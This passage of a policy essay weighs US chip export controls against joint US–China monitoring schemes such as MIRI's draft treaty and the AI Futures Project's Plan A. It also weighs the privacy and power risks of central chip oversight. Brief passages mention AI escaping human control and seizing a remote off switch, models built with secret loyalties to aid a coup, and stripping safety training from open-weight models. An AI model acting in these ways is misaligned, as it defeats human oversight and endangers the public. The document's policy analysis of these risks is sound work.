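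Amodei kept to this position in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and supports talks with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The analysts Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds write in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too, which is an argument for the tightest possible export controls.

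So the calls for pacing strengthen the case for denial, but they also weaken one of its attractions, which is that it doesn't need an autocrat's consent. If democracies use their lead to make time for safety, the lead shrinks. Once it is gone, they must speed up again or reach some agreement with Beijing, which would need that consent. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. The two aims are compatible if Beijing believes that cooperation would end the restrictions. Amodei's coalition offers that in principle, but only to governments that give up the kind of repression the Chinese Communist Party relies on.

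### Four years of American controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips. It also restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without permission. Nvidia responded by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links but kept the processing speed AI work needs. A year later the department stopped considering link speed, so both chips needed licences too.

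Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but very fast memory. That made it poor for training but rather good for inference, and therefore for surveillance.

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and added controls on the parameters of some models. It was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, but allies and chip companies objected. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients.

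In April 2025 the administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant licences. Nvidia agreed in August to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

Trump next approved sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25% cut for the government, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump* (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing speed, which is more than six times that of the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing rule so that it would judge applications for the H200 and a similar AMD chip, the MI325X, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and a seller's shipments to China could not exceed half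 of its American sales. Chinese buyers also had to check their own customers, to prevent a civilian cloud company from renting the chips to the army.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called selling advanced AI chips to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). But the sales turned out to be small. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described only a few Chinese orders for the H200 chip.

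By then the argument had moved to chips that Chinese companies used without importing them. American law covered selling chips but not renting out their computing power, so a Chinese developer could legally train a model on banned chips in Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides such computing power and that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

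A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Russia or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, because Washington considers smuggling more likely there, although American-owned companies are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have foreign factories make their chips.

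"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Commerce Department calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750 \text{ H100s}$$

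At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule should therefore stop Chinese companies from legally renting enough chips to train a leading model. It restricts inference less, because the limit applies to each data centre, or to several that the operator has linked. A customer could stay below it at many separate sites and still answer a great many questions.

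Whether officials enforce such rules depends on relations with Beijing. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Congress is considering bills that would give it a say over licences, require officials to track exported chips, and make allies match American limits on chip-making equipment.

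### What the controls have achieved

Export controls have had their clearest effect on Chinese manufacturing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Congress that the controls had already hurt China's ability to produce advanced AI chips in quantity, though their full impact would take time (Clark, 2025). Huawei is expected to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in a year, for example, Huawei's could grow by a quarter and still fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's. Chinese factories are growing much more slowly than the market, partly because they can't yet make fast memory in bulk.

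Smuggling has made up some of the shortage. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $400,000, the alleged scheme involved 50,000 to 67,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is roughly ten times as large. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, trained its latest model on banned chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained theirs in Southeast Asia.

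Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms. It estimates that ending H200 licences and strictly enforcing controls against smuggling and remote access would double the American advantage in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. Anthropic quotes a similar estimate of about elevenfold for tighter controls.

A ratio like this can be turned into time. If both countries' computing power grows at the same steady rate, the country with less has what its rival had some years earlier:

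$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{ratio of computing power})}{\ln(\text{growth factor per year})}$$

Epoch AI finds that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold gap is a lag of about two years and a twelvefold gap is a lag of about 2.7 years, so doubling the gap adds about nine months.

Chinese models are much closer than that. Anthropic says the American lead is "at least several months" but calls such estimates uncertain. Some of the difference may arise because several American companies split their country's chips and use many of them to serve customers, or because Chinese researchers have found ways to use chips more efficiently. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It alleges that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

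American officials have taken up the complaint. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy published a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves them from investing in their own data. Other observers expect the chip shortage to push Chinese laboratories to find better methods of their own. Anthropic agrees that the laboratories are innovating, but says this has not so far made up for the shortage.

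If Chinese models are so close to American ones mainly because they copy them through distillation, even very strict chip controls could leave China only a few months behind for as long as American companies sell access to their models. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and notes that a laboratory still needs a good deal of computing power to distill a model. If efficient research matters more, stopping distillation would widen the gap by less than Anthropic hopes.

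### Would China make its own chips anyway?

Huang and others in the technology industry have argued that withholding chips pushes China to make its own sooner, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American ones. Amodei understands the aim as tying Chinese buyers to American supply chains, as Analytics India Magazine reported, and thinks this approach suits telecoms equipment better than something as powerful as AI.

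Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips before the controls began, through its Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund. The weak demand for the H200 supports this, since China did not become noticeably more dependent on American chips when Washington offered better ones. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips for the sake of self-reliance, and Beijing would presumably keep trying whatever Washington sold.

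Anthropic adds that if Chinese companies can meet demand at home with American chips, Huawei has more of its own chips to sell in poorer countries.

Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 show how much depends on Chinese factories. Under the softer policy, Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers.

| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows well |
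|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Strict enforcement gives the larger gap in both columns, but Huang objects that enforcement itself could move China from slow growth to faster growth. The United States would then have a fivefold lead in 2030, the same as under supervised access with slow Chinese growth. Its lead in 2027 would still have been larger, and Amodei thinks the next few years matter most. Someone who expects AI to develop more gradually has less reason to accept faster Chinese growth in exchange for a larger early lead.

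### The view from Beijing

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony in AI. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, argues that an overwhelming American lead could be dangerous for everyone if Chinese leaders came to believe they had little time left to act. They might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage American AI projects before the lead became permanent. A war in Taiwan could also destroy the supply of chips that the American lead depends on.

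Some of the people building Chinese AI already distrust the American companies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to take over the work he loves, but feels he has no choice but to join a "cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on without him. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thinks everyone should have it openly and cheaply. The race he describes is between companies, and it would exist without export controls. But a policy of keeping China permanently behind would plausibly make such people less willing to slow down.

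Anthropic replies that a close race is more dangerous, since neither side dares to be careful. The fear of a close race and the fear of provoking Beijing both seem reasonable, which makes it hard to choose how large a lead to aim for. A lead of a few months probably wouldn't frighten Beijing into anything drastic, but it wouldn't leave much time for safety work either. A two-year lead might leave that time and also frighten Beijing into drastic action.

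### Repression at home and power abroad

An autocrat who spies on his own citizens does not necessarily threaten anyone else. Bauschard agrees that democracies need strong defences, but argues that Amodei does not show why an authoritarian China would go on to dominate democracies by force. Drones need good software, but they also need factories, minerals, energy and trained units, which a slightly better model does not supply.

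Anthropic responds that China already uses AI in ways that affect other countries. The Chinese army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, the government uses AI in hacking foreign companies and agencies, and Chinese surveillance exports have helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent. These are good reasons for other countries to be concerned, though they fall well short of showing that China would use a lead in AI to conquer anyone. People who worry about entrenchment don't need to predict a war, because they think a government that its own citizens can never remove is bad enough.

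Denying chips to authoritarian states does not directly prevent misuse of AI by democracies, which would hold most of the world's chips if the policy succeeded. To address this danger, Amodei wants courts and legislatures to oversee fully autonomous weapons, and a ban on using those weapons domestically. He would also stop governments from buying personal data in bulk, and would guarantee anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

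His coalition would require these safeguards from its members, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition could enforce them only by threatening expulsion. A small member that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips. It is much harder to imagine the others expelling the United States if an American president used AI to defy the courts. The Netherlands could stop selling lithography machines and Taiwan could stop making the chips, but Taiwan relies on American arms to deter China, and the Netherlands relies on the American army to deter Russia.

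## The case for a regime in which rivals monitor each other's chips

Some people want the United States and China to accept limits together and check each other's chips, as an alternative to denying chips to China. Most of them worry more about whether anyone could control the most powerful AI than about which country builds it. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, and "alignment" to mean the unsolved problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intended.

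### Fear of a rival's AI and of one's own

A government has good reason to seek and keep a lead in AI if it fears only its rival's systems, but much less reason if it also fears its own, because the leader would be the first to build something nobody could control. This is the view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but could not stop anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

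A country that is behind has a different worry. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, imagines Vladimir Putin watching Russian jobs go to American companies and wondering whether AI will find a counter to his nuclear weapons any month now. Denial makes that fear worse, and the leading country still can't slow down for longer than its lead lasts. Under a joint monitoring regime, each government could slow its own companies while seeing that the other had done the same.

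This case is more convincing the more likely a loss of control seems. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, a risk no regulator would accept from a nuclear power station. Someone who expects companies to solve alignment as part of their normal work will see a joint regime mainly as a way to throw away the American lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan.

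Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. He argues that Chinese laboratories build so heavily on American progress that slowing it would slow them too.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have written a full treaty with commentary. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers had solved alignment, possibly for decades, but would let people keep using existing AI.

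An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement and could act only when both countries agreed. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of this body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The draft leaves it to negotiation whether other powerful states would also get council seats.

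Members would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which the 2023 American executive order required a report, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and better methods will get more out of the same computation.

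By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, register it and put it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies would still own their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals would have to register.

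The training-time formula shows why the cut-off is so low. At 40% of capacity, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the ban:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

Scher and colleagues assume, in a cheat's favour, that the chips run at 50% of capacity and use less precise numbers, which doubles an H100's speed. These assumptions cut the time to two years.

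| Size of run | Rule in the draft | 16 H100s at 40% use | 16 H100s on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Above this, inspectors must approve | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Above this, no further training of older models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Above this, no new training at all | 5 years | 2 years |

Few developers would wait two years for a model that was outdated in 2025, so the cut-off works fairly well for the main ban. It works much less well for the rule on older models, because someone with 16 unregistered chips could take a strong open-weight model from before the agreement and exceed the limit on further training in ten weeks. Scher and colleagues say the cut-off might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. That would double all these times, but exceeding the limit on further training would still take less than five months.

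A cheat could also link many small sets of chips over the internet. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover the link. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that the largest successful run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. If frontier runs take 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, though, 0.1% of that is 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, which is already close to the threshold for MIRI's ban.

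The hardest part of the draft to accept is its ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years and less than a single H100 after three. Governments would soon have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore outlaws work on better general-purpose AI methods and limits medium-sized training runs to approved techniques. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a ban could work for AI because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, few enough for governments to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

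Countries that stayed out of the regime would not be allowed to have AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Members would refuse to sell them chips or chip-making equipment, and could impose sanctions. If an outsider still seemed to be building superintelligence, members might take stronger action to stop it. Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for it here. They expect Russia and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council to join only if it serves their national interests. Russia would have to either accept rules written by the United States and China or face a complete ban on the chips it now buys through China.

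### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, centres on the same two countries but proposes a very different use of the time. It tells the story of a deal year by year, beginning with an alarmed American president in the late 2020s. The paper presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. It estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt something like the plan, and about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if they do.

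Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into secure data centres that each side could audit. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The chips would eventually contain software that lets either government halt them.

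The team estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo gives a similar figure in the interview: about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. But if China hid 1.5% of its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, it would have 30,000. Those could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the size at which MIRI would ban runs, in a little over three months.

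Plan A accepts the risk of a hidden project because it compares that project with the open ones. It calculates that a secret programme using 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, as long as everyone else kept improving. Scher and colleagues reject this comparison, arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are right if one superintelligence anywhere would be a disaster, but the share matters more if the main danger is one side getting far ahead of the others.

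Plan A therefore has to let AI progress continue. Washington and Beijing set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, though governments could extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved. Alexander adds that arms agreements rarely last long enough to justify a slower plan. For example, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

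The two plans also differ on research. MIRI would forbid much of it, while the AI Futures Project would make companies publish it. Data centres that train models would release records of their work, including training methods and each model's design, while those that serve customers would stay private. The AI Futures Project hopes this would let outside scientists spot dangerous practices and help companies in other countries catch up.

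In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic objected that AI has advanced because researchers publish openly. Google, for instance, freely published the design on which today's language models depend. If someone published a far more efficient method, the critic argued, limits on large data centres would no longer be enough to keep anyone safe. Defenders of Plan A replied that secrecy is also a problem, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could run it on hidden machines without the other noticing. They added that the plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Another participant preferred a variant that restricts the supply of chips much more tightly and does not restrict algorithms, and guessed that this would often gain 15 to 30 years.

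Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander describes them as observers with less than a real vote. The authors predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. The United States has most of the world's AI compute today, so American companies would have to accept a very different distribution.

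### Separate institutions or a single project

In a 2025 paper, Haydn Belfield proposes four institutions. First, governments would regulate their own developers according to how much computing power those developers use. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that these national rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models in a joint project. China could take part in the first three institutions but not the fourth, which is meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead.

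Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that states pool frontier AI development in one international organisation, whose members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. Monitoring would be simpler than under Plan A, because any frontier-sized training run outside the organisation would be a breach. But the members would have to agree on where to put the machines, and the host country could seize them in a crisis. Scher and colleagues would consider such a project only much later, as one possible condition for lifting their ban.

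### Guarding against dictators

The MIRI draft guards against dictatorship mainly by preventing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that on the present course a private company will build it, perhaps with government agencies, leaving one to ten people in control. They admit that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and suggest limiting that power through narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries. They still think this danger is far smaller than the danger of letting the race continue.

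That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a superintelligent dictatorship. It does little to stop a ruler who wants to use today's AI to read messages and identify protesters, since the agreement lets everyone keep running existing models. The Chinese Communist Party would also control one of the two governments on the council.

Concentrated power is a central concern of Plan A, and Kokotajlo ranks it second only to losing control of AI. If companies had to publish how they trained their models, a president or chief executive would find it much harder to build in a secret loyalty, one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. With ten or so companies in several countries near the frontier, no single group would command an overwhelming army of AI systems. But Kokotajlo told the interviewer that publicity would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become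 a dictator. He would add honest AI advisers for voters, a ban on AI systems with extreme powers of persuasion, and a dividend for every citizen.

The dividend matters because in the plan's scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, so hardly anyone could put pressure on a government by striking. A generous dividend would give people money to organise with, but a government that controlled it could threaten to withhold it.

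*AI 2040* also claims that power would not concentrate in China by default, because China would lose the race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that this is true only of power over the world's leading technology. Inside China, AI could concentrate power further in the party-state. Spreading advanced AI across several countries keeps any one government from dominating the others, but each government could still use its share to dominate its own people.

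Friedman argues that a US president could not simply impose Plan A, because Congress, the courts and the private owners of the data centres would all have a say. The same institutions would resist an American autocrat. They might no longer be able to restrain a president strong enough to push the deal through quickly.

Belfield hopes that a project shared among allies would be harder to misuse than one owned by a company or a single state. But in his scheme, a country earns access to chips by regulating advanced AI well, so an autocracy that did this might qualify. Members of a shared project could stop one another from taking it over. Whether they would use it to protect anyone's freedom depends on which governments had enough votes to decide.

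### Who decides what is allowed

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a more basic political criticism of Plan A. It argues that the plan explains in detail how each government would see what the other's chips are doing, but not how the two would agree on what the chips may do.

The critic's example comes from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system acquire new abilities after its release. This could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety checks done before a model's release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, a practice is banned if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

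The critic sees this as just power politics with better information. Governments sign agreements partly to leave less to fight over later, as World Trade Organization members did when they accepted a procedure for trade disputes. Plan A would also let each side cripple the other's computing power. Before accepting that, officials in Washington and Beijing would surely want to know what happens when they disagree. The critic suspects that Plan A omits the procedure because none would suit both sides. Two countries can't outvote each other, and neither would want a third to cast the deciding vote. There is also no particular reason to expect hard bargaining to produce wise decisions about AI, although in the scenario it mostly does.

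Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and thought they had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better, and said that even a loose arrangement, with open research and governments handling disputes case by case, would be much better than the present situation. The critic answered that the looseness gave governments a reason not to sign.

Kokotajlo is probably right that the two presidents would argue better if both could see the research. But the critic asks whether they would ever get that far, and the reply to that is weak. The MIRI draft shows that a procedure is possible. Under its rules, a medium-sized training run goes ahead only if inspectors from both countries approve it and every technique is on the list. If continual learning were not on the list, it would stay banned in such runs until the technical body added it and neither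 government vetoed the addition. The presidents could still disagree, but everyone would know which rule applied in the meantime.

This works for MIRI's proposal, which is meant to keep most things forbidden. But lowering a limit for more than thirty days also requires both governments to agree, so a deadlock could leave a limit too high as algorithms improved. The same default would suit Plan A less well, because that plan depends on raising the ceiling every few years. If the ceiling could rise only when both sides agreed, the government in less of a hurry could demand something in return each time. Beijing might ask for an end to export controls, for instance, or Washington for limits on Chinese arms.

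## The case that central monitoring would itself concentrate power

An agency that governments set up to prevent permanent dictatorship might make one easier to establish if it could see what the world's AI chips were doing and halt any of them. A government that wants to entrench itself needs to know what its opponents are planning and to be able to stop them. If people come to rely on AI for business advice, engineering and political strategy, a body with these powers could learn a great deal about their plans by reading their requests, and could stop a company or an opposition party from working by switching off the chips it relies on.

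Supporters of chip control admit that it could concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues write that governments could also use it to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They think control over computing is fairly widely spread today and that centralizing it further carries serious risks. If states pooled advanced AI in one international project, the worst outcome would be an oppressive government taking it over, a danger for which they cite Caplan. Hackers or an AI system that had escaped control could also seize a remote off switch, and a central store of records about computing would attract spies.

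Critics who call strict chip controls draconian add that the damage might be permanent. Voters can usually repeal a bad law. But if AI can protect a government from coups and protests, and that government also controls everyone else's access to AI, no one may be able to take the power back. These critics think building such a system is especially unwise while democratic institutions are weakening in many countries.

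### What inspectors could read

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which also criticised Plan A for having no way to settle disputes, contains the most specific complaint about privacy. Under Plan A, the United States and China would audit nearly all of each other's AI chips. According to the essay, they would use optical taps, which copy the signals passing through fibre-optic cables, and both governments could read people's requests to AI systems as plain text.

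Plan A does include some "zero data retention", which means that the operator doesn't store what users ask or what the model answers. But the critic reports that its authors would cap the amount of computing that could run this way:

| Records kept | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share if the world reached every cap | Compared with all AI compute today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.6% |
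| Some, by chance | 100 million | 0.1% | 6 times |
| No privacy guarantee | 100 billion | 99.9% | 5,800 times |

The middle cap alone is about six times the world's present AI compute, so people could perhaps keep using AI much as they do now, with partial privacy. But only comparatively weak models could run without any records, and the critic expects business and politics to depend on the strong ones. The fully private allowance would come to one H100 for every 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people.

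The critic also calls these guarantees detachable. Each government would have elaborate ways to catch the other in a forbidden training run, but no way to check that the other had deleted its own citizens' conversations, and little reason to want one, because a Chinese official loses nothing when Washington spies on Americans. One reader argued more generally that for every plan that spreads power there is a nearly identical one that doesn't, and that the governments carrying it out would always prefer the second.

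Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, is much better than one global dictator. He accepted that Washington and Beijing might adopt Plan A and later drop its privacy rules, but thought governments could turn to surveillance under the alternatives too. He also said the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing were private. That concession weakens the complaint about the size of the caps, but it doesn't show how to enforce them.

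### How much of this power governments already have

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A would give the state the structures it needs for repression, and that its checks would detect a government leaving the deal rather than one abusing its own citizens. His employer would lose profits under the plan. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project answers that the American government can already see into data centres. The president can also use the Defense Production Act to direct a company's work, or export controls to block the release of a model. On this view, the taps would spread power by showing the public and foreign governments what Washington can already see.

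That is a good answer for training, because the public would be able to inspect how companies build their models. It doesn't work for private conversations, which would stay closed to the public while becoming easier for governments to read. Readers of both exchanges also objected that existing powers have limits. American officials who want someone's conversations today normally have to ask a company and give a reason, but with a tap in the data centre they might not have to ask. A president who tries to take control of a company may also lose in court.

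Chinese companies are much less able to refuse their government, so taps would add less to what the security services there can already get. The loss of privacy would probably be greatest in democracies, where officials now have more difficulty reading what people write.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected other responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz replies that income-tax reporting, the war on drugs and the response to Covid all restricted people more severely, and for worse reasons, without turning America into a dictatorship. But he would like to undo many of those restrictions, which suggests that governments often keep powers too long.

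### The ban on new open-weight models

People can run a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines, where neither a company nor a government sees the conversation. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would stop companies from producing new open-weight models after 2030. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but says nobody would search computers for the models people already have.

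The reason for the ban is that developers can't recall a model once its parameters are public, or stop people from removing its safeguards. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics processor. Kokotajlo accepted that without a ban terrorists would probably engineer a pandemic eventually. But he thought that by then better defences might prevent the worst, and said the plan could work without the ban.

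The best open-weight models may disappear anyway. Alexander notes that the latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and doubts that companies will give away models that cost $10 billion. The critic of Plan A also thinks open-weight models are unlikely to survive, but sees no reason to stop defending them. Few people run the best ones at home, but medium-sized companies can run them on their own servers, and some start-ups use them to sell private access to everyone else. The critic compares them to strong encryption, which the police can't treat as a sign of guilt if plenty of ordinary people use it.

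Another reader suggested that companies in several countries would compete on privacy, since the ceiling on capabilities would keep them from competing on how capable their models were. European governments might also audit a shared system to check that none of them was reading the others' secrets. The critic doubted that foreigners would get access to anything so secure. Alexander points out that foreign companies comply when the US government tells them to block American users. A dissident in Moscow or Beijing would probably have even more trouble reaching a private foreign service, so they might lose more than most people if there were no new models to download.

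### Chips and controlled medicines

Alexander's main reply, from July 2026, is that critics exaggerate what the rules involve. He compares them to the rules for Xanax, an addictive anti-anxiety drug. American makers and sellers of Xanax already have to register and accept inspections, as the chip industry would under Plan A. Pharmacies also record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply still costs only $14, and nobody thinks the system has led to tyranny. Alexander expects similar rules to raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile.

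The burden would fall on few firms. Sastry and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 400,000 chips manufactured in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres.

Alexander adds that hardly anyone noticed when the Trump administration introduced comparable rules on customer checks and laboratory testing in January 2026. Those rules were conditions for selling certain chips to China. They show that companies can do the paperwork, but are little evidence of whether Americans would accept the same rules for data centres at home.

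The comparison with medicines works well for making and selling chips, but badly for what happens inside the data centre. A drug inspector may learn who takes Xanax, whereas someone who can read AI conversations may learn about a person's illness, business and politics. Similarly, inspectors who track uranium never need to know what people do with the electricity. Under Plan A, either government could also bring much of the economy to a halt once most work depended on AI, which a drug regulator cannot do.

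Alexander replies that conversations are already far from private. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier debated whether to warn the police about the killer's ChatGPT account, and the company had decided against it. Alexander's description of the present is fair, but it is also an argument for more privacy than Plan A's caps would give.

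Another of Alexander's examples shows how chip control could become more oppressive. The American ban on cocaine led to unannounced police raids, street searches and violent cartels. People can make and hide cocaine in small quantities, and many want it badly enough to take the risk. Chip control will resemble the rules on Xanax as long as dangerous AI needs huge data centres. If better methods let people build dangerous AI with a few chips, enforcement would start to look more like the war on drugs.

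Plan A considers a related problem, that someone could train a frontier model on ordinary phones and computers. It estimates that this would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A would limit it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At present growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s.

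### Would a race concentrate power more?

Alexander also argues that critics compare Plan A with an imaginary world in which nobody gains too much power. In a race without controls, one company might win as Google won in search, but it would collect the income that now goes to human workers all over the world. Its government would then want a share of that power and might seize the company or gradually merge with it. Plan A is meant to prevent this by spreading advanced AI among many companies in several countries.

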